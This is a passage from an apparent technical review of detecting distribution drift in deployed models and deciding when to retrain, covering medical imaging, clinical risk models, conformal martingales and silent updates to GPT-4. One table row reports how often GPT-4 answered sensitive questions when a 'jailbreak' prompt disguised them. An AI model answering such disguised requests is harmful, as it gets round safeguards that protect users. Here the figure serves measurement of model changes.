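Images have too many pixels for this method to work well. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared other ways of detecting changes in images of handwritten digits and small photographs. Their best method was to run a trained classifier on old and new images and compare its outputs, which for ten classes are ten probabilities per image. For each class, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. Because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, they required a p-value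 below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

The team simulated changes such as noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The table shows the share of these changes that each of three methods detected.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Compare raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Train a second classifier to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

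The size of the change strongly affects detection, and averages hide this effect. Comparing the classifier's probabilities detected 54% of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small ones.

### Alarms for harmless changes

Some of the changes that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one test, the old photographs showed objects from angles in one half of a full turn, and the new ones showed the same objects from the other half. The detectors found the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also reported a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers generally treat as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

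A drift alarm can also coincide with a drop in model performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports a test of an X-ray model on images from a different manufacturer's equipment. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test signalled drift, and the model's AUROC fell. A statistically significant change can therefore occur with or without a drop in performance.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, and a classifier that looked for 14 conditions. The most sensitive detector combined the classifier's outputs with a compressed version of each image, and compared batches of 500 images from different periods. When COVID-19 arrived, this detector signalled drift after some delay, but the classifier's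 average AUROC barely changed.

COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the stable AUROC does not show that the model handled it well. A program also extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such automatic labels too. The alarm was therefore a good reason to re-examine the model, but not evidence that the 14 predictions had become worse.

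In a further experiment, they deliberately changed the mix of patients. With batches of 4,000 images, their detector signalled a change only after they had replaced 40% of a batch with X-rays of men. With batches of 500, it never did. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000. The detector was also more sensitive to some groups than to others. Replacing 5% of the images with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough, but for patients aged 65 and over it took 30%. This may be partly because the younger group was much rarer to begin with, but rarity did not explain the results for inpatients and outpatients.

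Input monitoring can be useful even when a hospital can check predictions against outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong for 7% of men and 20% of women, and staff check a monthly sample that is 90% male, matching the hospital's patients. They find an error rate of 8.3%. If the patients become 90% female but the sample stays 90% male, staff still find 8.3%, while the true rate is 18.7%. Kore and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a drift alarm would prompt staff to change their sample.

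### Changes that a model ignores

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed why a drift alarm need not mean harm. Their chest X-ray classifiers condense an image into 1,024 internal numbers, its representation h. The last layer calculates the outputs as z = Wh + b, where W and b are fixed weights. Because there are only 18 outputs, many changes v satisfy Wv = 0, and adding one of them to h leaves every output the same. For example, if an output were h₁ + h₂, raising h₁ by 3 and lowering h₂ by 3 would not change it.

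Badea and colleagues made six such changes. A test on the representation raised an alarm for all six, while a test on five of the classifier's outputs raised none. Both results were correct, because the changes altered the representation but not those five outputs.

They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and different brightness. Across two classifiers, the representation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Using the shift in the average predicted probability, they forecast the increase in this score with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. Forecasts based on the representation tests were no more accurate than the guess.

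This does not make output monitoring better in general. When Badea and colleagues measured harm by the loss of AUROC instead, one of the representation tests gave the best forecasts. Both classifiers also had AUROCs (0.73 and 0.71) below the 0.75 that the study's plan required. The researchers kept them but narrowed their claims. In two other models with AUROCs above 0.75, tests on the representation again raised alarms when the outputs had not changed. All the image alterations were artificial, so the alarm rates do not show how often a hospital would get harmless alarms.

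### Limiting false alarms under continuous checking

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for a single use. If a team runs it every month on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A stricter threshold lowers this chance, but every further check still raises it. Conformal martingales avoid this by accumulating evidence in a running value whose expected value stays constant when there is no drift.

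The procedure has four steps:

1. **Score the new case.** The score measures how unusual the case is, for example by the difference between the prediction and the outcome.
2. **Rank it.** The p-value is roughly the share of cases, including the new one, with scores at least as high. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. **Place a bet.** The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each case. Setting ε to −1 bets on low p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.
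4. **Check the total.** The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches a chosen level c.

Without drift, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the game lasts. The chance of ever reaching a wealth of c is therefore at most 1/c. If the chance of reaching 100 were 2%, a gambler who stopped there would have an average wealth of at least 2, which is impossible in a fair game that starts at 1. An alarm level of 100 thus keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. After a harmful change, wealth can grow quickly. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise it from 1 to 111.

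The guarantee assumes that the order of the cases carries no information when there is no drift. House prices often don't meet this assumption, because one month's price depends on the last, so the monitor could raise an alarm even though the market's behaviour has not changed.

An ordinary conformal martingale also responds to harmless covariate shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by weighting past cases. If a sepsis model's patients become younger on average, for example, the weighted version gives past cases from young patients more influence, so it compares new errors with those expected for the new mix of patients. It raises an alarm if the weights cannot account for the change, or if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. A separate martingale monitors only the inputs.

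Using both monitors together helps to separate the kinds of drift. An alarm from the input monitor alone suggests a covariate shift that the weights can handle. Alarms from both suggest a more extreme covariate shift. If only the weighted martingale raises an alarm, concept drift is more likely. In an experiment on American medical-expenditure data, the input monitor stayed low after a concept drift, as expected from the earlier proof about unlabelled data, while the weighted martingale raised an alarm.

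On the same data, a mild covariate shift set off the ordinary martingale but not the weighted one. After a harmful concept drift, the weighted martingale took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 for a method that tracks a measure of error directly, with both at a false-alarm limit of 1%. The weighted martingale was also more than three times as fast as that method on two other datasets.

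Label delay remains a problem despite these results. The scores in *WATCH* use true outcomes, so if an outcome takes 30 days to arrive, the bet on it must wait just as long. A model that handles 20 cases a day would need about six days of new outcomes to reach 116 cases, so the alarm would sound around day 36.

### Detecting harm with few or no outcomes

A team can often afford to check a few cases promptly, even if checking all of them would cost too much. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined a small number of checked cases with many that another model had judged. In its simplest form, the estimate is

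error = judged error on unchecked cases + (true error − judged error on checked cases)

Suppose a judge model marks 12% of a chatbot's 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. On 100 other answers, people mark 18% as wrong and the judge marks 11%. The judge's rate is seven percentage points too low on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 7 = 19%. If the judge usually agrees with people, this estimate varies less than one based on the 100 checked answers alone. The monitor raises an alarm when, with high confidence, the average error since monitoring began has risen by more than a set tolerance.

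Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 without. From step 200, they introduced questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only labelled answers. With GPT-4.1, the strongest judge they tested, the combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 450.

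The saving was modest. Between steps 280 and 500, the model gave about 3,500 more answers. The researchers had allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have made the monitor slower to raise an alarm. In a similar test on images, the same monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at 800, while a monitor without labels raised none.

The language-model experiment used harder questions, not questions whose correct answers had changed. Outdated knowledge could be a more difficult test, because the judge may have learned the same outdated facts as the model it grades. If both models treat a removed software function as current, the judge will mark a wrong answer as correct. The human-checked answers would still correct the estimate on average, but the judge would do little to speed up the alarm.

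Other detectors use no new outcomes. D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, looks for disagreement between plausible versions of the same model. During training, it learns a range of possible settings for the last layer. It then draws many versions from this range and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. If this rate is higher on a new batch than on 90% of batches from the original data, D3M raises an alarm.

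The table shows how often three detectors raised an alarm on 50 new cases when the change was known to reduce accuracy. Detectron also measures disagreement, but it needs the original training data and more training during use.

| Data | Output comparison | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 12% | 83% | 74% |
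| Tissue images from another hospital | 87% | 96% | 99% |

D3M's results were unstable, especially on the heart disease records, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using larger batches.

They also tested whether D3M would avoid false alarms. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-year periods. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing shares of patients of other ages, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

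D3M can do this because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce both disagreement and errors. Like any detector that doesn't use outcomes, it cannot detect pure concept drift. The absence of an alarm is therefore useful evidence that patients resemble those in the training data, but it does not show whether a new treatment has changed who survives.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose the share of patients without a recorded heart rate rises from 5% to 30%. A monitor may have stopped sending data, or the hospital may have begun to treat more outpatients, whose heart rates staff rarely record. A drift detector could give the same result in both cases, but the team should respond differently. If the equipment is at fault, engineers should restore the data feed, since retraining would fit the model to the fault. If the hospital is treating more outpatients, the team should first check how accurate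 the model is for them.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose recreating both kinds of change in older data with known outcomes. A team can then estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair to the data would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two kinds of change separately generally improved both estimates. To use the method, a team has to work out which part of the data has changed. Because the method relies on old outcomes, it cannot rule out a new relationship between inputs and outcomes.

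The two martingales in *WATCH* can help to identify concept drift, but they cannot reliably distinguish a broken sensor from a new population, because both change the inputs. The broken sensor gives the controller a false current state, while the new population gives it a true but unfamiliar one. An alarm based on errors can also come from incorrectly recorded outcomes, which Instacart's inexperienced shoppers may have produced.

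Engineers can therefore start an investigation by comparing raw sensor readings with the values that reached the model and looking for recent software changes. If the data are sound, staff can check a fresh sample of outcomes, particularly for the cases that differ most from the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that this targeted checking could distinguish harmful from harmless changes with far fewer labels than a full evaluation, although their labels were available immediately.

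A team may need to limit the model's use before it knows the cause of a problem, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts. Badea and colleagues suggest matching the response to the type of alarm. They say a change in the representation justifies checking imaging equipment and data processing, while a forecast of harm may justify human review or a return to an earlier version. Kore and colleagues found no trustworthy automated way to identify the cause of drift, and they call for hospitals to have guidance on how staff should respond to an alarm.

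## Experiments on when and how to retrain

Once a team has confirmed that a model is outdated, it has to decide how much of the model to change. Many clinical models calculate a patient's risk p from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a fact about the patient, each w is its learned weight, and b starts at 1. The team then has five main options:

- **Recalibrate the intercept:** change only a, which raises or lowers everyone's risk together.
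- **Recalibrate the slope as well:** change b too, which spreads the predicted risks out or draws them closer together.
- **Refit:** estimate every weight again from newer data.
- **Extend:** add an input, such as a new blood test.
- **Replace:** build a new model, perhaps with a different method.

Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes an example from Davis and colleagues, who fitted several models of kidney injury to 2003 records from American veterans' hospitals. The models continued to rank patients about equally well until 2012, but they increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Lowering the intercept a by about 0.23 would roughly correct for that fall. A predicted risk of 20% would then become about 16.5%.

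Refitting can correct individual weights, but it needs far more data. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports a full refit, to Chinese patients, of a model that predicts complications after lung surgery. Opening the chest raised the odds of complications by 64% in the original model but lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. This reversal may reflect a real difference between the hospitals, or it could be chance. The refit raised the model's AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.703.

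### Recent data or more data

A team that refits a model must also choose how far back its training data should go. Suppose a lender sees 200 loan outcomes a month and about 5% default. An estimate from the latest month is typically off by 1.5 percentage points by chance. Using twelve months of data reduces this error to 0.4 points, but the data are on average five and a half months old. If the default rate rises by 0.1 points a month, the twelve-month estimate is only about half a point behind and is clearly better. If the rate rises by 0.5 points a month, the twelve-month estimate is nearly three points behind, and the latest month is better despite the noise.

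Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured this trade-off with a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to American patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table shows four of their strategies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

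| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Recalibrate the intercept on the latest quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.761 |

Refitting the model on one quarter's data meant estimating 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, and the differences the refitted model predicted between patients were almost entirely noise. Changing one number worked as well as refitting on two years of data.

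The study has two limitations. The model was weak, since giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have produced a Brier score of 0.115. Refitting might have helped more with more predictive inputs. Schnellinger and colleagues also updated the model with each quarter's one-year outcomes before testing it on the following quarter, but a real transplant service would have had to wait another year for those outcomes.

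Updating a model can also make it worse when nothing has changed. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method gave worse-calibrated predictions than leaving the model alone, presumably because each update fitted some noise.

### On a schedule or after an alarm

Scheduled retraining needs no drift detector, but the team has to choose an interval. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared intervals on records from 2019 to 2024. Without retraining, the model's daily bed error (how far its forecasts missed the number of beds needed) rose from 2.73 in the first year to 10.6 in the last. The average error was 2.57 with weekly retraining, 2.61 with fortnightly and 2.73 with monthly. Retraining at all therefore mattered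 more than the choice among these intervals. Similarly, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found almost no difference between quarterly and half-yearly retraining, with AUROCs of 0.892 and 0.893, compared with 0.875 for a model that was never retrained.

Frequent retraining gives an emergency department's model recent outcomes because the department quickly learns whether it admitted a patient. It could not do this for a lender, which waits much longer to learn whether a borrower repays.

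Alarms can prevent unnecessary updates. Davis and colleagues monitored a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, and used a statistical test to choose the smallest adequate update. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, their method retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in six years. The updated model's predictions were better calibrated than those of the original model and of one retrained every year.

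*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* combines an alarm with a moving window to update a COVID-19 survival model. After every 500 new patients, the procedure measured average calibration error on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded 0.03. All the updating methods tested improved calibration considerably. Recalibration was chosen partly because it needed fewer patients, and changing the intercept alone was almost as good.

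The third option is to update continuously, as the French electricity forecasters did with a Kalman filter that adjusted its multipliers after each new outcome. This is fast, but it leaves little time to check a new version before it takes effect.

Most of these comparisons were made by replaying old records. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that models may behave differently in live systems, where inputs can arrive later or in another form. Recalibrating the intercept for all patients can also leave predictions too high for one group and too low for another, as with the renters and homeowners whose default rates moved in opposite directions.

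### Weighing retraining against error

Retraining costs money and staff time, so a detectable loss of accuracy does not always justify it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare schedules by their total cost,

cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period), with α = c/(eN)

where c is the cost of retraining once, e is the cost of one mistake and N is the number of predictions per period. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, each mistake costs 50, and retraining costs 45,000. Then α is 0.09. Retraining pays only if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than nine percentage points, for example 1.5 points a month for more than six months.

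Nobody knows these reductions in advance. An earlier method, CARA, from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), estimates a "staleness cost" for keeping an old model and compares it with the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues object that CARA assumes the difficulty of the task stays constant. Their method, UPF, uses the records of past models to forecast the accuracy of the current model and its possible replacements. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining.

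The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. A cost of 1 equals getting every prediction in one period wrong. ADWIN retrains whenever it detects drift, and the last row shows the best schedule that someone who knew the future could have chosen.

| Method | Retrainings when α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings when α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
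| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best possible schedule | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

UPF nearly matched the best schedule when the cost of retraining was high, but retrained too rarely when it was low. ADWIN could not adjust to that cost. In the results, UPF beat the other methods on six datasets and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays, although according to the abstract UPF was consistently better on all seven.

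In the experiments, all mistakes also counted equally, and new outcomes were available after every period. A hospital would have to count a death the model failed to predict much more heavily than a false alarm, and allow for the delay before outcomes are known.

### An alarm that retraining switches off

Retraining can make a model worse if the model has influenced its new training data. Suppose a hospital's model sounds an alarm when a patient's risk of deteriorating is above 30%. It flags 100 similar patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond by treating them, which halves the risk, so only 20 deteriorate. A model retrained on these records learns that such patients have a 20% risk, so it no longer sounds the alarm. If doctors relied on the alarm, they stop treating these patients early, and 40 in 100 deteriorate again.

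The retrained model's 20% estimate was correct for patients whose doctors had received an alarm, but the hospital now uses it to decide who needs no alarm. At the next retraining, the model would learn the 40% risk and restore the alarm, and at the one after that it would remove the alarm again.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses a smoother version of this performative effect, in which a higher score leads to a stronger intervention. If h(z) is the risk that patients have after doctors act on a score of z, each retrained score is h applied to the previous one. Because h falls as z rises, the scores alternate above and below the value z₀ at which h(z₀) = z₀. They settle there if doctors respond weakly enough, but generally tend towards a permanent oscillation between two values if the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or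 steeper. The paper also shows that even when the scores settle, acting on them does not generally prevent as many bad outcomes as possible.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The records came from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

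- A hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- A hospital used a kidney-injury model and later built a mortality model from the resulting records. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

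HealthDay adds that the specificity losses were measured with sensitivity fixed at 90%, so each model still identified nine in ten of the patients who had the outcome but raised more false alarms. If specificity fell by 20 percentage points, a model would raise 200 more false alarms for every 1,000 patients who were going to survive.

The second scenario shows that a team can have this problem because of a model it did not build. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records contain patients who looked likely to die and survived because of an alarm. All the losses are simulated, though, and losses in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works.

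Ordinary performance monitoring can start this process. In the example of the 100 patients, the original model predicts a 40% risk and only 20% deteriorate, so a monitor that counts errors would report concept drift. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant while its alerts led to more and more treatment. Once the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the observed share of correct alerts differed from its true value by about 65%. A team could easily retrain or abandon a model because treatment prompted by its alerts had prevented the outcomes it predicted.

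### Harmful predictions that come true

The harm a model does can also make it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

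Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months with radiotherapy, but only 20% of the second group survive that long without it. The groups are equal in size. If the hospital uses the model to decide not to treat patients with fast-growing tumours, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while 20 more in every 100 of these patients die within six months. Retraining would lower the model's prediction for them from 40% to 20%, which would seem to confirm the decision not to treat them.

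A rise or fall in AUROC alone therefore cannot show whether a model helps. In the simple case where a hospital previously treated everyone or no one, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a team must also know which of these the hospital did and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. They also prove that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. Such a model may still be useful for informing patients. Liley and colleagues accept ordinary retraining for scores that do not guide treatment.

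### Ways to recover the untreated risk

To correct the alarm model, the hospital needs to know how many flagged patients would deteriorate without an alarm. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when and how predictions influence care, because most proposed corrections need this information. Even with these records, a model that simply takes treatment as another input may learn that treatment raises the risk, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients.

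The hospital can get more direct evidence by withholding the alarm for a random sample of patients and training the next model on their outcomes. With 100 held-out patients from the example, it would estimate the 40% risk to within about ten percentage points, but 20 more patients would deteriorate than if their doctors had received the alarm. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines this conflict. Withholding the alarm is harder to justify once it has become part of standard care.

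The hospital could limit the harm by withholding alarms only from patients close to the 30% threshold, whose need for treatment is least certain. This is a restricted form of the lender's experiment with loans it would normally refuse. It would give no evidence about the patients at highest risk, so the model would still depend on old records or assumptions for them.

Causal models avoid withholding anything. Ansari and colleagues estimate the effect of treatment separately and then remove it from the observed results:

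true share of correct alerts = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

If the hospital flags 10% of its patients and the alarm lowers deterioration among them from 40% to 20%, the overall rate falls by two percentage points. The formula gives 0.20 − (−0.02)/0.10 = 0.40, which is the flagged patients' risk without the alarm. In simulations, the method closely tracked the true values. But it depends on a correct estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients have distorted that estimate. It also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital stay.

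Liley and colleagues propose specifying the intervention, for example by fixing which treatment follows from each score. Developers then know what happened to each patient and can allow for it, but doctors lose some discretion.

### Forgotten conditions and inherited errors

A model retrained on a short window of data can lose its ability to handle rare dangers. If a dangerous drug reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a window of 2,000 patients, as in the COVID-19 study, has only an 18% chance of including at least one case. Continuing to train an existing neural network on recent cases does not solve this, because the same weights handle common and rare conditions, and adjusting them for one can alter the response to the other, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

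The usual test would barely show the loss, since failing on every patient with the reaction lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A team can keep a library of rare cases, include them in each round of training and require every new version to pass a separate test on them. Someone must also review the library, because if doctors have since found a better treatment for the reaction, the model will learn an outdated response from the old cases.

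Retraining can also prolong the effects of a temporary data fault. Suppose a laboratory feed fails for two months, and the hospital's database stores each missing potassium result as zero. The existing model gives poor predictions until engineers repair the feed. A model retrained on those two months learns from thousands of zeros unrelated to the patients' condition, so it may give potassium too little weight. If so, it will underestimate the risk for patients with dangerous results long after the repair. A test on other cases from the same two months may not reveal the fault, because those cases contain the same zeros.

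Misleading outcomes can carry over too, for example if a lender retrains on payment records from the months of forbearance in 2020.

### Trying out a new model

Because retraining can introduce such faults, a team should treat a new version as an untested process model. In shadow running, the new model receives live inputs and records what it would have decided, while the old model stays in control. This can reveal missing inputs, slow responses and unexpected differences between the two versions' decisions. Shadow running would have exposed the potassium fault if the team had compared the two models' predictions for patients with abnormal results.

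However, shadow running would wrongly approve the retrained alarm model. The new model predicts a 20% risk and 20% of the patients deteriorate, but the two match only because the old model is still in control and prompting treatment.

A staged release can reveal the error, because the new model makes real decisions for a small part of the population. If the hospital randomly assigns 100 of these patients to each version, about 40 deteriorate under the new model and 20 under the old one. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. Patients are harmed while the evidence accumulates, so the hospital should set in advance a limit at which it will stop the release. For a lender that waits eighteen months for defaults, each stage could take at least that long.

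To roll back quickly to the previous version, the team must keep the old weights and software, and a data feed that the old model can still read. Rollback would restore the hospital's alarm, but it cannot reverse decisions already made, such as Zillow's agreements to buy houses. It also works poorly after real drift, because the previous model is outdated too. The team then needs another fallback, such as having staff make the decisions.

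### Re-identification in industrial predictive control

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries have faced the same choices for decades. In model predictive control, a program uses a fitted model of the plant to forecast temperatures and pressures, and chooses the valve settings that give the best forecast. The plant changes as deposits build up in pipes and catalysts age, so engineers occasionally refit the model, which they call re-identification.

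Between these refits, the controller usually corrects itself by adding its latest forecast error to the next forecast. This resembles recalibrating the intercept, and it can hide an outdated model. Suppose the model assumes that opening a steam valve by 1% raises the temperature by 2 degrees, but deposits have reduced the true effect to 1 degree. To raise the temperature by 4 degrees, the controller opens the valve by 2%, but the temperature rises by only 2. The controller then opens the valve by another 1% and the temperature rises by 1 more, so it reaches the target slowly. If the true effect has instead doubled to 4 degrees, the first move raises the temperature by 8 degrees and the correction lowers it by 8. The temperature then swings indefinitely between its starting value and 8 degrees above it, much like the hospital's alarm.

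Engineers also know that data recorded while a controller is running a plant can be misleading. When the temperature drops, the controller opens the steam valve, so the records show open valves alongside low temperatures. A model fitted carelessly to these records could predict that steam cools the plant, for the same reason that a hospital model could predict that treatment makes patients worse.

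Engineers therefore often run a step test, deliberately moving a valve and measuring the response. They can compare the new model's forecasts with the plant's behaviour before giving it control. A step test usually gives results within hours or days, and engineers can keep the disturbance within safe limits. The closest equivalent in a hospital is to withhold alarms from some patients.

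## Model updates that users are not told about

Engineers at a chemical plant can test a refitted model before it controls anything. Many people who rely on a learned system cannot, because another company owns the model and decides when to change it. A business that builds a product on a language model usually rents the model through an API, an interface that takes text and returns a reply. If the provider changes the model, the business's own software keeps running as before.

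Here the learned system is the controlled process, and the person or program that relies on it is the controller. The controller's process model covers what the system can do, how it formats its answers and where it tends to go wrong. A silent update, which is a change to a deployed model that the provider does not tell these users about, can make their process model outdated immediately, even if nothing else has changed.

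### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early measurement of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks.

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes a program that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
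| Writes a program that passes once extra text is gone | 52% | 70% |
| Answers a medical exam question correctly | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Gives an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers it when a "jailbreak" prompt disguises it | 78% | 31% |

The programming results show how a better model can break a customer's software. The June version put its programs inside the marks that chat windows use to display code. A person would ignore these marks, but software that ran the reply directly would fail because its process model was wrong about the reply's format. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved more problems than the March version.

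In the prime-number test, the prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version about four, the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the result showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Regular fine-tuning then affects which capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt.

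Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had tested only prime numbers. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite".

Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include 500 composite numbers, and the new results partly support the objection. The March version correctly classified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites. The June version correctly classified 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites, so it was answering "composite" almost every time. The March version's 70% is better than Narayanan and Kapoor's result, but they had tested different numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30. In the revised study's range, about two-thirds of composite numbers are divisible by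 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit, so easy cases could explain most of the 70%.

Neither version of the study shows that GPT-4 had become worse overall. Zou himself says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that this is very difficult to say. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that distinguishing behaviour from capability does little to help customers, whose products can break when behaviour changes even if every capability is intact. The developer Willison (2023) was sceptical that GPT-4 had declined at all, and thought the lack of release notes might be more important.

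OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions by date, so the study measures how much an update can change a model. Measuring how often providers change a model without telling users requires repeated tests of a service whose name stays the same.

### Testing whether the replies have changed

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two different replies to the same prompt don't show that the model was updated. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on survey questions, 3% to 7% of its answers changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

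Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this comparison into a formal test. An auditor collects one sample of replies from a reference model and another from the API, and tests whether both come from the same distribution. The test can use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

where k is the similarity of two replies, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. Here p and p′ are replies from the first sample, and q and q′ are replies from the second. Suppose that two replies from the same sample match at 60% of positions on average, but a reply from one sample and a reply from the other match at only 50%. The result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero.

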